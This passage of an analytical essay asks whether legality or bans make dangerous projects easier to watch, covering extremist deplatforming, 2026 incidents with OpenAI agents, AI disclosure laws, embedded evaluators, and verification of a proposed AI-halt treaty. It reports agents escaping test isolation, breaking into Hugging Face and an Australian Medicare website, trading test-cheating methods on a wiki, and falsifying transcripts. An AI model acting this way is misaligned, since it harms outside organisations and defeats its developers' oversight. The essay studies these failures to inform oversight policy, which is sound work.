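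The least favourable result concerns Parler, a social network popular with the American far right, which went offline in January 2021. *Deplatforming did not decrease Parler users' activity on fringe social media* tracked what large panels of American desktop and mobile users viewed. Parler's users spent more time on other fringe sites, and their total activity on such sites did not fall significantly. This does not necessarily contradict the Reddit findings. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues counted posts on one new site for each community, so they missed people who moved to other sites or only read. Parler was also a whole network, and its users had similar networks available during a period of political unrest.

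People who take the trouble to move may also be more persistent. *The systemic impact of deplatforming on social media* (Mekacher, Falkenberg and Baronchelli, 2023) compared people banned from Twitter with people who used both Twitter and its rival Gettr. Both groups posted similar material on Gettr, but the banned users were more likely to stay there.

Tamar Mitts, a political scientist at Columbia University, examined displacement on a larger scale in her 2025 book *Safe Havens for Hate*. She traced more than 100 hate groups and militant organisations, from the Proud Boys to Islamic State, across platforms with different rules. According to Tech Policy Press, she found that groups migrate as a deliberate strategy. A group can leave a strict platform for a lenient one where it still reaches many of its supporters. Kirkus Reviews adds that the harm has often been done by the time a group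 moves.

Groups find it harder to keep official accounts when several platforms adopt similar strict rules, according to Lawfare's review of the book. This and Phillips's result for American allies fit a pattern in which restrictions work better when a group has fewer places to escape them. Groups that lose official accounts then spread their material through unofficial ones or adopt harmless-looking language, as the QAnon conspiracy movement did with the slogan "Save the Children". Unofficial accounts are harder to connect with an organisation, so stricter common rules may reduce a group's reach but make its members harder to identify.

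### Size, intensity and visibility

Most of these studies found that suppression makes a group's following smaller, but the findings on whether the remaining members become more intense are mixed. The backlash in the Facebook study faded, and much of the rise in activity per person on the new websites came from casual members leaving. The rise in toxicity on The_Donald is the clearest sign that people who stay may become more extreme, but the other community studied showed no such rise.

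None of the studies measured how much the authorities could see before and after a ban, although the argument that bans drive groups underground depends most on this. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues chose communities that had moved to public websites, partly because private channels were harder to study, both technically and ethically. The best evidence therefore comes from groups that remained visible, and it may understate how much other groups hide. Even Aleph, which Japan inspects instead of banning, moved some of its activity into vehicles and homes when officials closed its halls.

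A smaller group can be easier to watch if the police still know who belongs to it. Suppose a unit can closely watch 50 people. It could cover 48% of a network the size of the French one before the bans, and 89% of the 56 people who remained afterwards. But if half of those 56 managed to hide, the unit could watch only the other 28, or 50%, which is about the same share as before the bans. It would, however, have staff to spare for finding the rest.

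### What applies to a weapons project

The findings about money and recruits apply best to a project that needs many people, such as Aum's chemical plant. Losing casual followers would matter much less to a few chemists with their own savings and equipment. They do not need an audience, so the large falls in posting and viewing are weak evidence of how a ban would affect them.

The effect of a ban also depends on how many specialists a project needs. If half the core members leave, as on the forum, a weapons group might lose people it can't replace. Suppose each specialist has an even chance of staying after a ban. A project that needs one specialist survives half the time, while a project that needs four keeps them all only one time in sixteen if they decide independently. Close friends probably don't decide independently, and an isolated group may pressure members to stay, so the true chance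 for the larger project could be much higher.

A laboratory should take longer to relocate than a website. Members of an online community can follow a link to a new address in seconds, but a laboratory has to move equipment, materials and staff. This is difficult but possible, as Zhu showed when he moved his business from Fresno to Reedley. A project that consists mainly of knowledge or computer files would move more like an online community.

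Phillips's estimates are least informative about the worst outcome. He counted attacks of all kinds, and fewer shootings and bombings could make a country safer without changing the risk of a mass poisoning. A group short of money might give up an expensive weapon first, in which case a fall in attacks would be encouraging, or it might cut its ordinary attacks to save money for the weapon. His data can't distinguish between these responses.

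Horta Ribeiro and colleagues recommend acting early, because a community that has had less time to grow will take fewer people with it when it moves. The case for acting early should be even stronger for a group seeking weapons, which may not yet have found the specialists it needs. But officials know least about a group at that stage. For example, officials in Tokyo registered Aum without knowing that it had already killed.

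## AI companies that operate legally: what outsiders learn, and when

The companies that build the most capable AI systems are lawful businesses. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publish safety reports, deal with regulators and send executives to parliamentary hearings. Their record helps show whether legality makes a dangerous technology easier to watch. In 2026, AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks without constant instructions) at both companies broke into other organisations' computers during tests or training. For two of OpenAI's incidents, enough dates are public to measure how long the company took to notice and to tell anyone.

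### What outsiders can see

Anyone can try a model once a company has released it, and independent testers can measure what it does. Developers publish reports on the tests they ran and the risks they found. The largest data centres are too big to hide from satellites, though an undeclared one is harder to find.

Outsiders see much less of a company's unreleased models, the work its staff give them and how it trains them. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, spent months inside Anthropic studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, summarises METR's findings. METR estimated that capabilities were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It thought AI's contribution to the research probably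 explained most of the acceleration. Someone who looked only at released models could still have argued that progress had jumped once and otherwise kept its old pace, but the unreleased models made that argument hard to sustain. Anthropic redacted the part of METR's report that analysed what might slow the acceleration.

The incidents of 2026 began with internal AI models, the part of the business that outsiders see least. A research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release did most of the hacking at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Another internal OpenAI agent, without the safeguards of public models, got into an Australian government website. Nuclear inspectors had a similar problem at Tuwaitha, in Iraq. Iraq was breaking its agreement, but no law required OpenAI to show its unreleased models to anyone.

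### What the law makes companies disclose

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, and has extra rules for large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) sets out the duties. Large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. Before releasing a new model, they must publish a summary of its abilities, limits and safety assessment results. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months. This summary covers work outsiders can't see, but the company writes it.

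Developers must also report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The term covers unauthorised access to a model's core files, a loss of control that kills or injures someone, harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model deceiving its developer to get round safety controls. A large developer that fails to report can be penalised up to $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company just above the revenue threshold.

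*OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the European Union requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to its AI Office within 15 days, and the most severe within two days. The European Commission has been able to enforce its rules on such models since August 2026, and has issued its first binding requests for information. Companies must answer these requests, but they can ignore letters from legislators. After the Hugging Face incident, two American congressmen wrote to OpenAI to ask whether it knew of similar cases. One of the congressmen, Pat Ryan, says the company refused to answer.

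During 2026 the American companies mostly had to report on themselves, which is much weaker oversight than having outsiders observe how they operate. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will require audits from 2028.

### Nine days at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. The test environment was supposed to isolate the agents from the internet and from each other, but the agents got around both restrictions. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

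Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an autonomous agent had attacked it. The company had reported the intrusion to law enforcement but did not know who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. On 17 July OpenAI, a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On 20 July OpenAI found that its own agents were the likely source and told Hugging Face. It told the public the next day.

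Measured from the intrusion, identifying the source took nine days, far less than the decade that Iraq's enrichment programme went undetected. But OpenAI had seen signs of trouble much earlier. The following dates come from two OpenAI documents, its technical report and *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

| When | What OpenAI noticed | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the incident in July were still unaware of the board's significance |
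| 27 June | An alert led staff to agents misusing an internal service during the hacking test | On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
| 5 July | After a crash, staff found that agents had gained administrator control of the service | Took it offline, closed the known gaps and resumed hacking tests on 7 July |
| 19 July | An alert showed unusual use of internal credentials | Began stopping the tests, and made the link to Hugging Face the next day |

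The lag was 55 days, counting from 26 May, when agents first got round the internet restrictions by exploiting the internal service. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on, and OpenAI accepts in hindsight that some could have prompted an earlier response. The decision of 27 June is the easiest to understand, since a hacking test is bound to produce suspicious activity. By 5 July the company knew that agents had taken over one of its systems, and it restarted the tests two days later. Different people held different pieces of the evidence, as with the Japanese police before the subway attack.

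The two companies identified the source by comparing their evidence. OpenAI found Hugging Face passwords among files its agents had stored, and Hugging Face had already replaced two of them after the attack. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server during its investigation. A lawful company that makes that phone call can expect embarrassment, inquiries and perhaps a lawsuit. A developer defying a ban would probably have kept quiet, because calling would have exposed its whole project.

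### Eighty-three days in Australia

The second incident began earlier and took much longer to become public. An OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics website belonging to Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system, and retrieved non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what followed from documents the government gave parliament on 23 November.

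The breach took place before dawn on 19 June in eastern Australia, when it was still 18 June in the United States. OpenAI's security team had recorded it by 12 August. On 10 September, 83 days after the breach, the company emailed an address for public tip-offs at Services Australia, the agency in charge of Medicare. Counts of 84 days combine the American date of the breach with the Australian date of the email.

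OpenAI took up to 54 of those days to find the breach and at least 29 more to report it. The government then added its own delays. Staff first saw the email about a day and a half after it arrived. They confirmed the weakness on 15 September and took the website offline that evening. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the breach on 19 September, three months after it happened.

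The harm seems to have been small. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records, and officials rated the impact as low. The worrying part is that the government learned of the breach from an email OpenAI sent. At a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" without it, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. Services Australia had noticed nothing in twelve weeks, whereas Hugging Face noticed an intrusion within days. OpenAI found the breach only because the Hugging Face incident had led it to review old training runs, The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports.

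Kwon apologised and said that OpenAI wanted to understand the facts before contacting anyone. It now notifies people even when its information is incomplete. It also monitors models in real time during training. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks 'not good enough'* reports his evidence that the monitoring allowed the company to alert New South Wales to another breach within 48 hours. This is one case, described by the company's own executive, but it suggests that much of the 83-day delay was avoidable.

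By then OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents. It was spending over $500,000 a day to search about 50 petabytes of records, using some 7,000 specialised chips. Few regulators could pay for a search like that. Even inspectors with a legal right to enter OpenAI's offices would depend on the company's machines to learn what its agents had done.

### What a reporting deadline can change

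American disclosure laws did not cover either incident. The loss-of-control category in California's SB 53 requires a death or an injury, and nobody was hurt. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a broader bill before signing SB 53. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind both bills, calls the narrower coverage a mistake.

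Even a law that covered such breaches would have only partly shortened the Australian delay, because the deadlines run from the day a company discovers an incident. If OpenAI discovered the breach on 12 August, a 15-day limit would have produced a report by 27 August, 69 days after the event, and a two-day limit would have produced one by 14 August, after 56 days. Neither limit would have led OpenAI to discover sooner what its agent had done. To speed up discovery, a law would have to require companies to monitor their models during training and testing. OpenAI has since asked California to add such a requirement to SB 53, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*.

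California is considering going further. Varona (2026) reports in *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* that on 18 November the state published recommendations for security standards, ongoing oversight of developers and powers to respond to emergencies. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expects how California implements SB 53 to influence AI rules elsewhere in the United States and in other countries.

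A deadline also depends on a company admitting that something reportable has happened. For about two months, OpenAI's agents used a little-visited German programming wiki to exchange ways to cheat on tests. The Nightingale collective, a group of independent researchers, counted more than 15,000 edits by AI agents, and about half the accounts had names referring to OpenAI. The company confirmed the incident only after Reuters had reported it. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had done so. It argued, correctly but conveniently, that the industry had no standard for disclosing this sort of behaviour.

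The European Commission then confirmed that it had received a report from OpenAI about the wiki, but would not say when, so it may have known about the incident before the public did. A confidential report can help officials, but it doesn't warn the owners of other websites agents might use next.

METR has counted 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped from test environments or faked results. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants companies to track such incidents systematically and let independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones. Like the count of secret nuclear programmes, this count omits cases that nobody has noticed. The lags in these two cases have the same bias.

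### What capability tests can establish

Governments and independent testers try to learn what a model can do before it causes harm. One measure used by METR, an independent tester, is the time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR calls estimates above 16 hours unreliable, because only 5 of its 228 tasks are that long.

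Five tasks are far too few to measure a model's success rate. If results on different tasks are independent, a model that would succeed at 55% of such tasks in the long run has about one chance in twenty of passing all five, so even a perfect score is compatible with a success rate not much above half. With fifty tasks, a model with a true rate of 94% would have about the same chance of a perfect score. The measure is therefore least precise for the most capable models, which regulators most need to understand.

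Models can also behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested. The tests themselves have faults. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the set it was using in July. METR says that some tasks were impossible because of design mistakes. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 93% of those that came up on the agents' message board, which suggests that the test helped to cause the behaviour.

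OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. It reports that the models' tendency to attack computer systems during this test can fall more than a hundredfold with ChatGPT's normal instructions and software. That is reassuring about the product, but much less so about the company's internal work, where there are no outsiders and the safeguards may be absent.

Testers may also have too little access to finish their tests. Britain's AI Security Institute found a general way round the safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 after six hours of expert work. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but the institute could not properly test the final version, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). The institute had no power to delay the release, and the newsletter adds that a company has no obligation to take a tester's advice.

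Reviews after an incident may become harder too. METR learned a great deal from the agents' written reasoning, the ordinary language in which a model works through a problem before acting. OpenAI found in its own tests that the reasoning of its newer model, Astra, reveals substantially less about possible misbehaviour, so a reviewer with the same access would learn less. METR also found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated.

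### Employees who speak out

Staff of an AI company are much better placed than inspectors to notice dangerous work, and a lawful company can't easily stop them from resigning or talking to a reporter. SB 53 requires developers to set up internal channels for safety concerns. It also forbids retaliation against covered employees who disclose information about catastrophic risks, and lets them sue. The Soviet biologist Vladimir Pasechnik had to defect to reveal what he knew, while the employees who told Reuters about the wiki only had to trust the news agency not to name them.

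Employees who talk to outsiders still take risks. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a reprint of a CNBC report. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed for how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this, and outsiders can't tell who is right. Balesni says that former colleagues are now afraid to speak and worry that the company will search their phones. If so, the dismissals, whatever the reason for them, may discourage the conversations that evaluators depend on. SB 53 may not protect these employees, because routine discussions with an evaluator are not necessarily disclosures about catastrophic risk.

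### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to place independent evaluators inside the company with access comparable to an employee's. Sam Altman of OpenAI quickly promised the same. At the White House on 29 September, the leaders of several AI companies signed a voluntary accord that encourages them to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. By December, these promises and METR's earlier review of the Hugging Face attack had produced the following arrangements.

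| Announced | Company and evaluator | Access | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI: METR, with a Redwood Research employee | Three people, six days on site, about 1,300 transcripts | OpenAI set the dates in scope and could redact non-public information |
| By early October | Anthropic: Accenture | Comparable to an employee's | Anthropic pays Accenture and has a joint business with it |
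| October | Anthropic: METR | Six researchers with employee-level access | Small team for a large company |
| 16 November | OpenAI: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire | Apollo has six people for four months, with selected models and data | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information |

METR's review of the July attack is the best evidence of what such access achieves. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents were trying to find or steal the answers to their test, but METR concluded that the attack was mainly an attempt to work out how the automatic scoring worked. This difference matters for preventing a repeat, and the public would not have known about it from OpenAI's report alone. OpenAI also invited the reviewers back twice, extending the review from a planned two days to six, and gave them more records after they pointed out gaps.

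But the terms limited the review, which did not cover the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own systems or the company's response. Peter Wildeford, a policy researcher, told Nolan that such terms made a truly independent investigation impossible. METR took no payment but used roughly $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI. It also had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that it described as often unreliable. METR acknowledged that its staff knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again, and that this affected some of their decisions about drafting and redactions, although they stand by their conclusions. An inspector with a legal right of entry would have less reason to worry about losing access.

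Accenture has a different conflict of interest. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Accenture has run a business group with Anthropic since the two announced a partnership in December 2025. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they assess. METR has no comparable business, but it has few people. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, the security specialist Jacob Krell points out that large banks have teams of resident examiners, and doubts that six researchers can audit a company like Anthropic.

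The November agreements at OpenAI are more generous than the August review in some respects. Apollo will publish two reports, on whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. OpenAI may not demand a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how redactions limit its conclusions. However, Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* praises the choice of evaluators but argues that their access falls short of what Altman promised. OpenAI presents the agreements as fulfilling the White House accord, whose terms are less demanding.

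All these evaluators have access because the companies agreed to it. That access gives them more means to inspect than any American regulator seems to have, but they have no right to keep it if a company withdraws its consent.

### Inquiries, pauses and money

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, can compel companies to hand over documents. CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* reports that the agency confirmed the investigation on 30 September. It began before OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack, and also covers METR, according to NDTV Profit's *US FTC Launches Sweeping Probe Into OpenAI, Anthropic, Other AI Labs*. In mid-October the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil subpoenas for records of security incidents and safeguards, marketing material and privacy information,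 according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. Eight state attorneys general had sued OpenAI the day before. By early December the FTC had announced no findings. The agency's concern is harm to consumers, which may include little of what worries people about unreleased models.

Supporters of legality can point to several events in this record, few of which would have been possible with a developer in hiding. Hugging Face could announce an attack, compare evidence with the company responsible and get an explanation within days. That discovery led OpenAI to search its old records, where it found the Australian breach. OpenAI stopped all training and use of the internal model on 25 July, and delayed other large training runs. Investigators knew where to send subpoenas, and an Australian committee had an executive to question.

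A critic can reply that nearly all of this information came after the damage, and that most of it depended on the companies' cooperation. Operating legally also helps companies develop AI. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital investment for 2026, much of it for AI data centres and chips. AI companies can also sell their products and borrow against future sales. METR's findings at Anthropic suggest that progress is speeding up.

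The evidence supports both sides, which describe different effects of the same legal status. Outsiders learned more in 2026 than they could have about a secret project, but they gained almost no power to stop dangerous work before an incident. The companies got the money whether or not anyone was inspecting them. A private developer could not raise anything like $725 billion for illegal work, although a government could pay for a secret project from its own budget.

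## A halt to advanced AI: could a hidden project be found?

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in California, thinks watching AI companies is not enough and wants governments to ban the most dangerous work. In November 2025 its governance researchers published a draft treaty to halt progress towards superintelligence, which they define as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The halt might have to last for decades, and a single hidden project could defeat it, so MIRI and others have studied how inspectors might find one. Most of these writers favour a halt, so the weaknesses they admit in the detection methods deserve more weight than their confidence that the methods would work.

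### What the draft treaty would forbid

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes a limit on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Training with more than 10^24 operations would be illegal. For training runs between 10^22 and 10^24, developers would need approval and would have to let inspectors monitor the work. Smaller runs would need no permission. California's disclosure law starts at 10^26 operations, a hundred times the level at which the proposed ban starts. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train, so training a similar model from scratch in the same way would be illegal, though people could keep using DeepSeek-R1 itself.

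Nobody can count operations from outside a building, so the treaty would also control the chips that perform them. Anyone with computing power equivalent to more than 16 H100s would have to keep the chips in a monitored facility. The H100, an AI chip from the American company Nvidia, cost about $30,000 in 2025, so 16 would be worth about $500,000. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), the United States and China would lead the treaty, and each could veto decisions. Members could request inspections at short notice and punish violations with sanctions or, as a last resort, a military attack. A country that wanted to leave would have to give a year's notice.

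The treaty would also restrict research into making general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. MIRI's researchers say that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they think limits on chips would soon fail without these restrictions.

These rules mainly guard against secret cheating. A country could also cheat openly by expelling the inspectors and using the chips it already has. At full speed, 100,000 H100s perform about 10^20 operations a second and would pass the legal limit in under three hours. If the treaty required countries to destroy their chips and the factories that make them, rebuilding might take a decade or more. MIRI's researchers decided against this so that people could keep using existing AI, and they rely on other governments to respond quickly.

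### Whether a ban would create hidden projects

Critics apply Kurzweil's argument about nanotechnology to AI. They argue that if careful companies obey a ban, less careful people will continue the work in secret. Some worry more about countries that never join the ban. MIRI replies that a coalition controlling advanced chips, chip factories and cloud computing could deter and detect work in those countries.

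Supporters of a halt can also reply that hidden projects are at least as likely without one. A government that wants superintelligence for military advantage has reason to hide its work from rivals whether or not a treaty forbids it. Without a treaty, it can also buy chips freely and recruit from a thriving industry. MIRI's researchers think that large secret state facilities probably don't exist yet, but that governments may start building them as they recognise how superintelligence would affect their power.

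This reply works better for states than for companies. AI companies operate openly because they need customers and investors, and a ban would give any that continued a new reason to hide. The number of hidden projects might therefore rise even as total work fell. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, guesses that effort on forbidden research would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, though he calls the figure speculative. That drop of at least 90% is far larger than the 47% of French far-right activists who dropped out after their groups were banned. But AI researchers have well-paid lawful work to move to, and most don't want to become criminals.

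### What each method measures

| Method | What it measures | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Production and sales records | How many chips factories made and who bought them | Chips can change hands after the sale |
| Electricity use | Large, steady demand throughout the day and night | Some factories and ordinary data centres look similar |
| Satellite images | Cooling equipment, power lines and heat | Small sites look like other buildings |
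| Inspections | Whether AI chips are present and what they are doing | Inspectors have to know where to go |
| Intelligence | Purchases, payments, messages and the movements of experts | Governments may not share or believe it |
| Whistleblowers | What a project is for | Insiders may stay loyal or afraid |

Production records are the most promising starting point because so few companies can make the chips. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) says that one company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the machines that print the finest circuits, and only three firms make the fast memory that AI chips need. Inspectors could count chips as they leave the factory and track them to a data centre, much as nuclear inspectors account for uranium. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About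 AI Development*, prefer this to searching for suspicious buildings. More than 80% of the electricity that data centres use goes to work other than AI, so a search for data centres would mostly find the wrong ones, including government sites that hold unrelated secrets.

Electricity records and satellites are better for checking whether the chip accounts are complete. AI chips run day and night, so their electricity demand is steadier than that of most commercial buildings. Large sites also need substations and heavy cooling equipment that satellites can see. Neither method proves that a building contains AI chips, but an inspector who enters a large data centre will recognise it at once.

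Getting inspectors inside a suspected site may be the harder part. The Chemical Weapons Convention already lets its members demand an inspection of any site at short notice, but according to Scher, none ever has. Governments may hesitate because they would look foolish if inspectors found nothing.

Inspectors at a declared site have to establish what the chips are doing. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) describe six largely separate ways to check in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. Three use technology, namely security features inside the chips, devices that record the data passing between chips, and sensors such as power meters. The other three are whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence. They think each could eventually verify compliance by itself, but that an adversary could probably get round the technical ones until engineers have done much more work. *Can Power Draw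 Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) finds that power readings alone put only a weak limit on hidden computing.

Closer monitoring also creates problems. A critic writing for War on the Rocks, an American defence publication, argues that each additional assurance may expose valuable secrets. Attempts to protect those secrets, the critic adds, leave doubts that domestic opponents can use to demand more assurance. British and Russian inspectors faced a milder form of this problem in the 1990s, when drug companies feared for their commercial secrets.

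Intelligence gathering and whistleblowing need the least new technology, but nobody can say in advance how well they will work. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) predicts that intelligence agencies will watch for changes in AI researchers' behaviour that suggest secret work. Scher proposes offering whistleblowers large rewards, like those of an American programme that has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010 for reports of financial fraud, and considering asylum for their families.

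Pasechnik defected fourteen and a half years after the Soviet biological programme became illegal, which allows a rough estimate of how often insiders speak out. If only 1,000 of the programme's staff knew its purpose, there was one such defection in 14,500 person-years. At that rate, a project with 200 informed people would run for about seventy years, on average, before one of them defected. The rate may be much higher where people can simply talk to a reporter, as OpenAI's employees did about the wiki.

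### The chips nobody has traced

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) divide enforcement into three tasks: preventing the misuse of monitored chips, tracking new chips, and finding undeclared existing chips. They think the last task will fail first, because inspectors have to search more places as the compute needed for a violation shrinks.

Koopmanschap and Barten take their figures for existing chips from Epoch AI, a research group that has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, Epoch attributes 1.12 million to China and the rest to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of these and leave roughly a million unaccounted for. Nobody has done this tracing, so the million is their rough estimate.

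A million chips is about 5% of the total, which would be a small error in most kinds of accounting, but it is still a very large amount of compute. If each chip were as powerful as an H100, a million of them running at full speed could reach the draft treaty's limit in about seventeen minutes. The chips are probably scattered among many owners, so the figure is best treated as a rough upper bound on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

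Inspectors may also know who owns a chip without knowing where it is. The data centres Epoch has located hold only about three million of the 20.2 million chips, or 15%. Epoch used public sources and looked only for large sites, so governments with sales records and powers of entry should do much better. A company that owns chips can at least expect inspectors to visit and ask to see them.

The following table combines Koopmanschap and Barten's assessment of what outsiders can detect with MIRI's timetable for registering clusters after a treaty begins.

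| Size in H100s | Rough power use | Time to reach 10^24 operations at full speed | MIRI's registration date | Chance of detection if nobody hides the site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | 3 hours | Day 1 | High |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 28 hours | Day 1 | Fairly high, mainly by satellite |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 12 days | Day 10 | Much lower |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | 117 days | Day 100 | Low |

MIRI's timetable gives inspectors about as long to reach each size of cluster as that cluster would need to complete an illegal training run, except for the largest, which they would have to reach immediately. But the timetable depends on owners reporting their chips and on governments enforcing the rule at home. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out that a determined owner could hide a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, although they think one with 100,000 would be difficult to conceal.

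The evidence for a dividing line at 10,000 chips is weak. It comes mainly from one test of a program for recognising data centres in satellite images. The program found every site above 10 MW and missed all four below it. Even a method that could find half of these small sites would miss all four about one time in sixteen. Intelligence agencies may also have better images and other sources, so the true line could be lower.

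### Smuggled chips

American export controls are a real-world test of whether governments can keep AI chips from a buyer who wants them. The United States restricts sales of its best AI chips to China, but the draft treaty's researchers estimate that smugglers have probably taken between 100,000 and 1 million H100s there. They cite no source for this estimate, which spans a factor of ten.

The estimate implies that smugglers diverted between 0.5% and 5% of the world's stock, which Epoch puts at 20.2 million chips. If so, the controls would have stopped China from buying freely but still let through enough chips to fill at least one very large data centre. That would be a serious failure for a treaty meant to prevent any large secret training run. However, the chips may have gone to many separate buyers, and a hidden project would still have to gather enough of them to be useful.

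A treaty could do better than the export controls have. The controls mostly restrict the first sale, and in 2024 Scher and Thiergart were still urging the American government to track resales more closely. Under the draft treaty, inspectors would follow each new chip from the factory, and China would help enforce the rules instead of gaining from every breach. But tracking new chips wouldn't recover those that have already disappeared, and there are likely to be more of these the longer governments wait. To find them, the draft proposes monitoring the black market and the repair trade, and running sting operations in which officials pose as buyers or sellers.

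### How quickly the target shrinks

Scher and Thiergart's figures allow a rough estimate of how long a large AI project would stay visible. A site with 100,000 H100s draws about 130 megawatts (MW), including servers and cooling. If performance per watt improves 1.6 times a year, chips made four years later could do the same computing with about 20 MW (130 ÷ 1.6^4).

Training methods also improve. Suppose the compute needed to give a model the same abilities falls by two-thirds each year. After four years, developers would need 1/81 as much (3^4 = 81), so work that once took 100,000 H100s would take about 1,200. Those 1,200 would draw about 1.6 MW, and newer chips could do the same work with about 0.25 MW. The site's electricity use would fall from that of a large town to less than that of many supermarkets.

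Both rates are uncertain, and Scher and Thiergart give no error range for either. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found a slower improvement in energy efficiency, 1.34 times a year between 2019 and 2025, when it counted the power needs of whole data centres. At that rate the same computing would still need about 40 MW after four years. The threefold gain in training efficiency is a historical average of uneven progress. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the compute required by a factor of about seven. Some of the most important advances also help small and large training runs by different amounts, so a small hidden cluster might not gain at the average rate.

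The next table shows how much the answer changes after four years. The twofold and fourfold rates are illustrations, not estimates from data.

| Yearly gain in training efficiency | H100s needed | Power with chips improving 1.34 times a year | Power with chips improving 1.6 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100,000 | 40 MW | 20 MW |
| 2 times | 6,250 | 2.5 MW | 1.2 MW |
| 3 times | About 1,200 | 0.5 MW | 0.25 MW |
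| 4 times | About 390 | 0.16 MW | 0.08 MW |

Better chips alone would leave the site above 10 MW, where satellite detection still works well. Any of the three gains in training efficiency would take it far below that. The choice between the two hardware rates matters much less than whether researchers keep finding ways to train with less computation. This is the strongest argument for restricting research as well as chips, but it also means that the halt's success depends on research, the activity inspectors can see least.

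Developers may also learn to train one model on chips in several places, which would make each site smaller. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart doubted that inspectors could reliably find such sites. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause*, however, argues that a combination of methods makes it highly unlikely that anyone could keep the whole operation secret. The two views are compatible if inspectors can miss individual buildings but still notice the purchases, people and communications that connect them.

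### Why research is harder to see

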